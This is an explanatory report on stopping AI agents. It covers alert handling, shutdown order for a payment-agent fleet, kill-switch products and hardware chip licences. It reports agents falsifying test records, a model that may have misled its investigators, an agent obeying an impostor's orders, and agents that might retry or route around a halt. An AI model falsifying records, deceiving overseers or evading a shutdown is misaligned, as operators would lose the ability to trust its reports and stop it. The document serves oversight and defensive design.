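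The investigators were independent of the company but relied heavily on one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. An evaluator who has to decide during a run whether to stop it would have the same problem and much less time. Records that the agents cannot alter, such as the bank's own list of payments, would help.

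Evaluators may also object too often. Someone who faces no consequences for a false stop but is blamed for a missed one has reason to object to almost everything. Evaluators therefore need to see the downsides of stops as well as what they prevent, and someone should keep a record of their false alarms.

Simultaneous reporting would send serious alerts to the operator and an outside body at the same time, so the operator could not first decide which ones to pass on. It would not require an evaluator in every building. But the payment company's monitor would send 10,094 alarms per million runs, nearly all of them false, and the outside body would soon stop reading them. It could receive only the 585 or so that a second check confirms, but then the operator's staff would again decide what outsiders see.

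A reasonable compromise is to send any severe alert to an outside body automatically, with the evidence attached, unless the operator shows within 30 minutes that it is false. Under this rule, the outside body could have received the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, as long as the on-call staff's advice that the test need not stop did not count as showing that the alert was false.

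## Carrying out a halt across models, tools and servers

The model behind the wholesaler's agents runs in the developer's data centre, the harness runs on a rented server, and some of the payment orders are already at the bank. Each can continue for a while after the others have stopped. No single switch can stop the agents, so whoever carries out the halt has to choose where to act first.

### Six stopping sites

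Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent. Different firms usually control them, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | The model writes nothing more for the wholesaler | Requests the harness has already received |
| Connections to tools | Deployer | The agent loses the bank link or the mail account | The harness, which may retry or use another tool |
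| Server running the harness | Deployer or cloud company | The harness sends no more requests | The model, for other customers, and any copy of the harness started elsewhere |
| Servers running the model | Developer | The model answers nobody | The harness, with requests already sent to its tools |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | A firm without permission gets no more chips | Everything on chips already installed |
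| Power supply | Data centre or utility | All equipment on that supply goes dead | Equipment elsewhere, and every effect outside |

Cutting the bank link is the fastest way to stop the payments, but the agents keep running. An agent that can't reach the bank may try again every minute, or email a clerk and ask her to make the transfer. Shutting down the harness stops those attempts too, unless another program restarts it. Operators often install such programs to recover from crashes, and the programs treat a deliberate halt as a crash.

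Stopping a model halts an agent only if the agent's harness cannot switch to another model. Some operators keep a backup model from a second developer, so their agents could continue after a short delay. Processors are currently the weakest place to carry out a halt because export controls restrict who may buy chips, not what runs on them. Engineers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves.

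The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly concluded in August that ending an agent's processes may not be enough, Gulf News reports. Its advice says emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. For a fleet of agents, Perez adds the channel they use to communicate to what a halt should cover. In the Hugging Face attack, that channel was a shared store of software components, which no list of models, servers and tools would have included.

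### Shutting down the payment agents in order

There is no settled procedure for taking an agent out of service. Bengio and colleagues name the main tasks, such as revoking credentials, ending helper agents and background jobs, and keeping audit evidence, but leave how to do them safely to future research. The following order would suit the wholesaler.

Suppose a clerk finds at 14:00 that the fleet has been paying some invoices twice since 13:00. The agents have issued 90 payments in that hour. The bank has completed 50 of them and is holding 30 for release at 17:00. The gateway sent the other 10 as instant transfers and has not yet received confirmation of whether they went through.

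1. **Block new actions.** Staff set the payment gateway to refuse every request from the fleet, and do the same for outgoing mail and changes to the ledger. This takes seconds and works on all the agents at once, whether or not they cooperate.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Staff cancel the agents' logins to the bank, the mail server and the ledger, and the key that gives the harness access to the model. They also end any open sessions, since changing a password doesn't always log out a program that is already in. They need a separate bank login of their own, or they will lock themselves out before the next step.
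3. **Settle or cancel in-flight payments.** Staff begin with whatever will become final soonest. They ask the bank about the ten instant transfers, using each payment's reference number, and then check the 30 held payments against the invoices before five.
4. **Stop helper agents and scheduled jobs.** These include agents that other agents started, the program that restarts crashed ones, any script that renews their access, and tonight's batch run. A second person can start on this at 14:00.
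5. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy the harness's records, the agents' memory and the gateway's list of payments to storage that the agents cannot write to. They do this before giving up the rented servers, because the records may disappear with them.
6. **Confirm silence.** Staff look for activity in places the agents do not control, such as the bank's own list of payments and the developer's record of how much the wholesaler is using the model.
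7. **Repair completed effects.** Staff recover the duplicate payments and correct the ledger.

The slow steps come after the agents have lost their access, so staff can take care over them without giving the agents more time to cause harm. A different fault could change the order. If the agents were sending customer records to a stranger, for example, staff should cut the outgoing network connection before dealing with the bank.

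| Payments at 14:00 | Number | What staff do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 50 | Compare with invoices | Included in the 57 below |
| Sent, no answer yet | 10 | Ask the bank, and resend nothing | 7 went through, 3 never arrived |
| Held until five o'clock | 30 | Compare with invoices | 6 duplicates cancelled, 24 released |
| All completed payments (50 + 7) | 57 | Recover the duplicates | 12 duplicates to repair |

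The ten unanswered payments need the most care. When the bank does not reply, either the payment failed or it succeeded and the reply was lost. Resending it is harmless if it failed but creates another duplicate if it succeeded. The bank can recognise a repeat if each payment has a unique reference number and the gateway reuses that number for the second attempt.

Staff can also mistake a quiet network for a complete halt. If a forgotten job runs every hour, ten minutes without activity is weak evidence that everything has stopped, so staff have to watch for longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs, or find and cancel every job first. It also helps to compare the number of agents launched with the number closed. If the launching program's records list 214 agents and staff have closed 209, five are still unaccounted for, even if the network is quiet.

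### Repairing what the agents have already done

One way to undo an action is a rollback, which restores a copy of the system saved before the fault. Rollbacks work well for files, and Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers save checkpoints of an agent's memory so that operators can restore them. An agent that restarts with the same faulty memory may start making duplicate payments again.

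A rollback changes only the wholesaler's own systems. Restoring the ledger to its state at 13:00 would delete the record of the double payments and leave the money with the suppliers. It would also delete an hour of the clerks' correct entries. The wholesaler therefore needs compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset completed ones. A refund offsets a payment, and a reversing entry offsets a wrong ledger entry while leaving both entries visible to an auditor.

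Compensating transactions usually run in reverse order, because later actions depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent created a record for a new supplier, ordered goods under it and paid a deposit. Staff should recover the deposit, cancel the order and only then remove the record. If they removed the record first, the order and the deposit would no longer be linked to a supplier.

Compensation often needs somebody else's consent. Of the twelve suppliers with a duplicate payment, nine might return the money within a week and two might credit it against future invoices. The last might be insolvent, making the wholesaler one of its creditors. Compensation can also cause new errors. If a refund request times out and staff send it again, the supplier may pay back twice, so each refund needs its own reference number.

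Some effects have no compensating transaction. The wholesaler can replace a leaked password, but it cannot make a competitor forget a leaked price list or recover a deleted file unless someone kept a copy. For actions like these, Perez proposes that the law require a delay between the instruction and its permanent effect, so that deleted files stay recoverable for a time and messages are held before they are sent. He would limit the rule to actions harmful enough to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

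A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI recommends rollback as soon as a monitor detects anomalous behaviour. That suits a test system, but automating rollback for payments would be risky because most alarms are false and each false alarm would undo legitimate work.

### What happens if the power goes first

Now suppose that a manager at the wholesaler panics at 14:00 and cuts the power to the room where the harness, the gateway and the ledger run. No new payments go out, but the bank is still holding 30, including the six duplicates. The list showing which ones to cancel is on a machine that now has no power, and the bank doesn't know about the shutdown, so it releases all 30 at 17:00.

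The gateway had the ten unanswered payments in its working memory but had not yet written them to the ledger. When the power returns, the harness finds ten invoices that appear unpaid and pays them, seven for a second time. The wholesaler ends up with 12 + 6 + 7 = 25 duplicates instead of 12, and may have lost the logs that would explain them.

Cutting the power is a poor first step, but it can be right if an agent is doing serious damage and nothing else has worked.

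Refineries and chemical plants also shut down in a set order, because the material inside may be hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Perez describes several layers of protection, starting with operators who respond to alarms. If they do not respond, an automatic system of sensors, control logic and shutdown valves brings the plant to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Plants need the later layers because operators make mistakes. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded, staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

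The automatic layer commonly has a fail-safe default, so a loss of power or signal pushes the plant towards the safe state. For instance, a shutdown valve may need power to stay open and have a spring that closes it when the power fails. The warning about cutting the power still applies, because a power failure is safe only where engineers have worked out in advance what each part will do without electricity.

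Sometimes the safe state depends on something that a halt switches off. In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by a combination of hand brakes and air brakes. The lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply them, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

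The wholesaler's five o'clock queue has the same weakness, since a halt may leave nobody able to cancel its payments. Holding the payments until someone approves them would avoid this.

### Attacks on the shutdown system

In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant, now known as Triton, that was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Without that shutdown, the plant might have kept running with unreliable safety controllers and no outward sign of a problem.

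Triton is good evidence that attackers will target the shutdown layer, and also that fail-safe defaults are worth having, since the controllers responded to the interference by stopping the process. So the wholesaler's gateway deserves at least as much protection as its bank account, because someone who can edit the gateway's settings unnoticed can make every later halt fail.

An attacker may also want to cause a halt. The Indian Express (2026) includes hackers among its objections to kill switches, since anyone who took control of one could shut down a healthy system. A halt command is more valuable to an extortionist if it can stop many agents at once.

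Singapore's media regulator, in a case study that Bengio and colleagues cite, recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, a set of management systems that the agent cannot access. If the wholesaler emailed its halt orders to a mailbox that its agents manage, an agent could archive an order without reading it.

### Checking who gave the order

An agent can also obey someone who has no authority over it. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator privileges. It had taken him for its owner mainly because of the name and the tone of the conversation.

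The shutdown probably did the least damage, because an owner can restart an agent. Deleting the files and handing over the privileges were much worse, and neither is part of stopping an agent. A halt command should therefore only be able to halt, which makes it far less useful to an impostor.

Perez argues that a system other than the agent should verify who issued a stop command and whether that person may order that particular intervention. In the wholesaler's case, the gateway could accept only orders signed with a digital key, then look up whether the key's owner may stop one agent or all of them. A time and a serial number in each order would let the gateway reject an old order that someone had recorded and sent again.

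Perez also wants physical equipment under an agent's control to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without credentials. He imagines a connected oven that an agent lets overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. Such a stop is compatible with authentication if the checks become stricter as a command's reach grows. An order sent from another city to freeze every payment in a firm should require a signature, but the oven's button needs no credentials because it affects only the oven in front of the person pressing it.

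### More than one route

Any single route can fail, so the wholesaler needs a second. If two routes each fail independently one time in 20, both will fail only one time in 400. But if both depend on the same administrator's login, and that login is unavailable one time in 50, the wholesaler will be unable to stop its agents at least one time in 50.

The best second route shares as little as possible with the first. Phoning the bank to freeze the account is slow, but it works even if the gateway, the network and every login at the wholesaler have failed. The bank must know in advance whose instructions to act on, including at night. Perez would require an interruption plan before deployment that binds every party needed to carry out the halt. Without one, the wholesaler might discover during an emergency that nobody at the developer has agreed to respond.

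A wide stop is less disruptive if people and agents use separate connections. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate channels for agents. Perez reports that a provider could shut these down while leaving human channels open. The wholesaler's clerks could then keep using the bank while every agent lost its connection. Chan and other colleagues have also proposed identifiers for AI systems. With reliable identifiers, the bank could refuse a single suspect agent and serve the other 199. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly recommends that firms today list all their agents, give each workload an identity and manage them in small groups.

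Both ideas fail if an agent uses a person's login. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* notes that an agent that pays a vendor twice does so with a real employee or system login, so security tools register the activity as an authorised user's. Separate channels would help only if the wholesaler also kept its staff's passwords away from the agents.

People who order a halt also need to see that the order has been received. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled train at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm and, seeing no response, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them. A manager who gets no acknowledgement of a halt order may similarly decide to cut the power.

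### Drills

A drill is the most direct way to find out whether a halt works. Homeland Security News Wire describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. It advises running the drill on agents working as a team.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a stop-command drill for a broadband company. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a vendor and a queued update to an account. Halfway through, someone withdraws the agent's permission. Staff then check whether the queued actions stopped, whether the credentials still work, whether delegated tasks ended and whether the logs recorded it all. A green light on the dashboard does not count as proof that the agent has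 stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* illustrates why with a hypothetical military logistics system that confirms an order to stop redirecting shipments while a delegated agent keeps redirecting them through another service.

The wholesaler could run the same drill on all two hundred agents at month-end, when the queues are full and helpers have started other helpers. It should measure the time from the order to the last action anywhere, because the harm a faulty fleet does depends partly on this delay. It should run some drills at night or with the usual administrator away, and at least one on the assumption that the gateway has failed.

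Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. If a forgotten job keeps running after every halt, the first good drill will expose it. But after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Tests with cooperative agents also give little evidence of whether a halt would stop an agent that resists, so some of the test programs should deliberately retry, switch tools and restart themselves.

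### Working without the agents

A halt is easier to order if the organisation can keep working without the AI. Perez calls for hospitals, banks and utilities to be required to keep essential services going at a defined minimum level during an AI-related interruption. For example, a hospital would still have to triage patients, and a bank would still have to authorise payments. Existing US continuity rules for such organisations deal with emergencies and recovery, but according to Perez none requires them to be able to provide essential services without AI.

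If the wholesaler's agents make 1,500 payments a day and two clerks can each make 20 an hour by hand, the clerks will manage 320 in an eight-hour day. Somebody has to decide beforehand which 320 matter most and keep the list somewhere other than the agents' server. Perez also recommends offline copies of essential records and tests of whether staff can restore them. The clerks will also need practice to make 20 payments an hour.

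A good fallback also makes it reasonable to stop sooner, on weaker evidence. If it halved the payment company's $10,000 cost of a halt, the threshold for stopping would fall from a 1% chance of danger to 0.5%.

### Kill switches on the market

Few companies automatically stop an agent that goes beyond its task. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, cited by PYMNTS, 11% reported blocking such agents automatically, 38% leaving the decision to a person and 24% only keeping a record. In 2026, security companies began selling products to fill this gap.

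Straiker (2026) announced its Agentic Kill Switch in August, saying it takes agents offline "in seconds" once a security practitioner decides to do so. CrowdStrike followed in the autumn with the AI Kill Switch. According to Cybernews, CrowdStrike says it lets a defender end an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network.

CrowdStrike's combination of ending the harness, blocking restarts and closing the network is sensible because it addresses three of the ways a halt at one site can fail. But these functions act on the agent and its connections, so the wholesaler would still have 30 payments waiting at the bank and ten with no response. They also might not reach an agent on a server that the product does not cover.

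The vendors' claims do not show how well the products work. Cybernews reports CrowdStrike's description and a competitor's criticism, but no test. Straiker reports that agents exceeded their authority in 85% of successful attack scenarios, but this figure comes from its own assessments and concerns how agents misbehave, not how reliably the product stops them. Before relying on either product, a buyer should ask for independent results on whole fleets, including the time to the last action and the number of agents missed, and should run a stand-down drill.

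### Whether anyone can switch AI off

The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. It says that AI systems run across many data centres with backup systems, so they can't be shut down from a single point, and that agents might resist. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. These objections are persuasive against a switch for all AI but much weaker against halting a particular system, where their strength depends on who runs it.

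An operator can usually stop its own agents, because it controls their credentials, tools and servers. The wholesaler can end its double payments without shutting down a data centre. The UK's AI Security Institute halted some of its own agents in July 2026, after they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Eurasia Review reports that the institute detected unusual data transfers on July 28, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. An agent that has copied itself to someone else's machine would be harder to stop, because its operator does not control that machine.

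A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, which customers use only through the developer's servers. Backup data centres protect the service against accidents, but they do not prevent the developer from shutting it down. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June showed that even leading models can be withdrawn. Withdrawal is a blunt measure because it cuts off every customer and leaves their harnesses running, possibly with another developer's model.

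The sceptics are right about openly released weights. The developer cannot recall copies that people already have, and Bengio and colleagues warn that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that gap persists, a developer that withdraws a hosted model for its dangerous abilities may have only about a year before something similar is available to download.

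Precautions for these models therefore have to come before release. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing what a model can do after deliberate retraining for harm. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of its training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove later. After release, people can still halt individual copies by closing the accounts and servers they use. If nobody can find the operator, the target of an attack has to block the agents from its own systems, as Hugging Face did in July without knowing who ran them.

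## Stopping at the level of chips and data centres

Someone running a downloaded model outside its developer's control still needs processors. The largest models need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips to train, and few firms can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production of the most advanced logic chips in 2023. Governments can restrict who buys these chips, inspectors can count them, and large installations use enough electricity to be noticed. A stop mechanism built into the chip would also work regardless of what the model writes or whether the deployer agrees.

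Shutting down chips or a data centre would be a poor way to stop the wholesaler's double payments, because it would also cut off the developer's other customers. Hardware controls are meant for cases where the operator can't or won't stop a system, or where someone has stolen or smuggled the chips.

### How an expiring licence works

A chip could switch off when it receives a stop signal, but its owner could block the signal by unplugging a cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. As with the payment agent's lease, the chip stops unless someone renews the licence.

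Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a long random number for use only once. The chip's owner passes it to the authority that issues licences.
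3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key, a secret number that never leaves its control.
4. The block checks the signature using the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero, its part of the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

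The nonce prevents replay, in which an owner resubmits an old licence. The old licence matches only the old nonce, and the block has since generated a new one. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who extracts it from the chip still cannot forge a licence.

Each block controls an essential function, such as adding numbers or sending data to the right part of the chip. If some blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. A gentler option is to slow the chip when its licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to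 1% of its normal performance.

The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so a chip working at half speed can run twice as long on the same licence. The owner can also build up a reserve if the authority signs several licences in advance. Petrie does not specify who the authority should be, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement.

### Firmware, security modules and sealed enclosures

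Embedded blocks can protect only chips not yet made. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), puts the check in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip rejects any licence whose serial number is not higher than the last one it used. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

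A firmware update could, at best, add licensing to existing chips within a year, because the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. But if an approved version of the firmware has a flaw, owners could exploit it indefinitely by not installing the fix. The design also offers little protection against physical tampering.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the US think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or it lacked a required licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Many commercial chips already contain some of the parts, and the report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to complete the work. Most of the difficulty is in protecting the module from an owner who can open the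 machine.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce more detailed rules. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This processor could let small groups of chips work freely but require a licence for a large training run. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the changes into new chips, retrofitting existing ones, and changing only the firmware or software.

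| Design | Where the check sits | Can it reach chips already sold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | The chip's existing firmware | Yes, through an update | Firmware flaws and physical tampering |
| Security module | One hardened component | Only in a weaker firmware version | An attacker has one component to defeat |
| Embedded blocks | Thousands of places across the chip | No | Little room in each block for defences |
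| FlexHEG | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | Perhaps, through retrofitting | Complexity, and one enclosure to defeat |

### How long the chips take to stop

Suppose every chip in a data centre has a licence that lasts T hours at full use, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. When the authority stops renewing, some licences are about to expire and others have just begun. The share of chips that have stopped after t hours is

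Share stopped = t / T, up to t = T

Half the chips have stopped after T/2 hours, and all of them after T hours. Chips would stop by accident at the same rate if the licence service failed.

| Licence length | Half have stopped after | All have stopped after | Share stopped by a six-hour service failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 50% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 25% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3.6% |
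| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 0.8% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 0.3% |

Published proposals cover most of this range. Petrie uses two licences a day in one calculation and monthly licences for a backup type of block. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working, which would act as a very slow off-switch.

Short licences allow a faster halt but make connection failures more disruptive, because a chip cannot distinguish a refusal to renew its licence from a broken connection. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that staff have time to restore contact, if necessary by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. If every chip kept a two-day reserve, a service failure of less than two days would stop none of them, but every deliberate halt would begin two days late.

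Software is much faster. A payment gateway can block a whole fleet within seconds. In the earlier example, a thousand agents together took six harmful actions a minute, or 120 during a halt that took 20 minutes. If their computing capacity instead shrank evenly over a one-day licence, they would take about 4,320, or about 30,000 over a seven-day licence.

Even these figures assume that the harmful fleet loses chips at the same rate as the rest of the data centre. An owner who opposes the halt could move the fleet to the chips with the most time left on their licences. If the fleet needed only 5% of the data centre's chips, it could run at full speed for 95% of the licence period.

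A large training run would be easier to disrupt. If it used 10,000 chips with seven-day licences, a licence would expire about every minute. Unless the owner had planned around the expiry times, the run might spend most of its time restarting. For agents already running, though, licences are less useful for quickly cutting off computing power than for keeping it off afterwards.

### What exists in December 2026

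Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware controls and rated each on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. The controls most relevant to a halt received these ratings:

| Control | Rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer's access | Currently deployable |
| Power meters detect large computing facilities | Currently deployable, for coarse detection |
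| Software checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Off-switches inside chips | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative |

A rating of "requires R&D" means an idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in December 2026, a broadly effective system would arrive between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

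Most of these controls were designed for training, but a halt usually concerns models already in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares them with 20 controls on models in use and finds hardware counterparts for 12 of the 20.

Simpler licensing already works in some Intel processors, which have features that customers unlock by licence. CNAS (2024) also describes a November 2023 demonstration in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict the use of an AI model. These examples support the basic idea, but they don't show that a licence would withstand a well-funded owner trying to break it.

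Nvidia's Sentry, launched on September 28 according to IT Brew, is the closest thing to a hardware halt for agents. It runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4, which sits on the only path between an agent and its model. NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. That would be far faster than waiting for a licence to expire, but the time is counted only from when Sentry recognises a violation, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* calls it an open question how reliably Sentry will do this.

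The operator also sets Sentry's rules, so Sentry offers no protection if the operator wants the agents to continue. It is separate from the chips that run the model and does not switch them off. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* reasonably calls it a safety net rather than a universal off-switch.

US legislation has concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, is meant to prevent chip smuggling to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that it would mandate location verification, but the committee's text is looser. As quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the text accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits, and gives the Commerce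 Department up to a year to require them. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says this version does not force companies to install location tracking or remote disablement.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

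A server in a known place can verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could be done. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Tracking works as an off-switch only if the chip stops when its location cannot be verified.

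### An internationally agreed halt

In July, AI company employees called for an international capacity to control the pace of AI development, but they did not settle how to enforce it. Ansari summarises two possible frameworks. Ramiah and colleagues' "Global Compute Pause Button" combines chip licences, chip registers and limits on computation. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

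Both depend on technology that is not ready, and neither exists as a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists basic open questions, including who would run an international off-switch, how widely AI could spread before the switch stopped being feasible, and how to protect the switch from hackers or from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other systems.

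With expiring licences, the number of signatures required determines how easily governments can halt the chips. Suppose five governments share the authority to sign. If all five must sign each licence, any one can cause a halt by refusing. If three signatures are enough, a halt requires three refusals, and if one is enough, it requires five.

Requiring every signature also makes accidental halts more likely. If each government's signing service is independently unavailable for 1% of renewals, about 5% of renewals will fail when all five must sign. When any three signatures are enough, about 1 in 100,000 will fail.

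A unanimity rule would also let one government threaten everyone else's computing. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because countries that import chips are unlikely to accept an off-switch controlled by the few countries that make them. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing the signing power and guaranteeing some uses that no authority could withdraw. A hospital could then keep running an approved model during a diplomatic dispute. But these guarantees would be hard to correct after the chips were sold, and a halt could not stop the uses they protected.

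The time to reach an agreement may be limited. The countries that make advanced chips can require these controls only while other countries depend on their chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence. Ansari warns that China could succeed before the slower technologies are ready.

### Tampering, stolen keys and older chips

An owner can take a chip apart, so embedded blocks have to make tampering expensive. Petrie designed them mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and the attackers had to disable half of them, they would need 50 million precise edits. Most common editing tools are also too coarse for circuits this small.

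Ansari agrees that even a state could not easily make such edits on thousands of chips, but doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against cheaper attacks, such as a brief voltage change timed to disrupt the licence check. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture would be more serious, because every chip could contain it. Petrie recommends guarding against this by using several types of block, auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

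Perfect protection may be unnecessary if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Ansari compares this standard with nuclear inspections. The standard suits an agreement between states that allow inspectors in, but offers little protection against someone hiding smuggled chips. Even a successful inspection might come long after the chips had finished the computation.

A thief who stole the authority's private key could sign unlimited licences without having to alter any chips. The authority could not simply replace the key, because the matching public key is part of each circuit. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. Losing every copy of a key would be just as serious, because the chips that relied on it would never run again. Keeping encrypted backups in several places makes this less likely, but each backup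 also needs protection from theft.

Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Governments could compel owners to install licensing firmware, or manufacturers could require it for warranties and future purchases. Neither would persuade someone with smuggled chips to install it. The old chips would gradually matter less as new ones were added. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, the older ones would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. But they could still run anything they can run today.

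### Small models and power cuts

Licences on AI chips cannot stop a small model from running on an ordinary computer. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the most advanced AI, because people can always find some unrestricted computing power. Training is also becoming easier to spread across many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

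A large fleet of agents needs a lot of hardware, even if each agent uses little. Chip controls could therefore limit the fleet's size and the number of harmful actions it takes before anyone halts it. They would do much less about a single small agent capable of catastrophic harm.

Cutting the power requires no new chips and can stop a data centre immediately. An official could order this under the emergency powers over infrastructure firms that Perez proposes. But many data centres have batteries and generators, so disconnecting them from the grid may not be enough. A power cut also stops every customer's work and, as the wholesaler's manager found, can destroy the records needed to clean up.

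Electricity meters are a less intrusive way to check that a halt has worked. If an operator says its data centre has stopped AI work but the site uses as much power as before, inspectors have reason to visit. They cannot conclude from the meter alone that AI work has continued, because climate simulations and other large computing jobs can use power in a similar way.

Cutting the power could also avoid the wait for licences to expire. In Petrie's design, every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. If the authority refused new licences and someone cut the power for a minute, the whole site would stay off when the power returned, however long its old licences had left. But every chip would also need a new licence to work again after an ordinary power failure.

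## Designing agents that accept being stopped

Chip licences, power cuts and payment gateways are meant to stop an agent whether or not it cooperates. A halt goes more smoothly if the agent cooperates, for example by finishing the current payment and not looking for another route to the bank. Researchers have worked on how to design such agents for more than a decade. Their results are mostly proofs about simple mathematical models of agents, and each design relies on an assumption that is hard to guarantee in a real agent.

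### Why an agent might avoid a halt, or seek one

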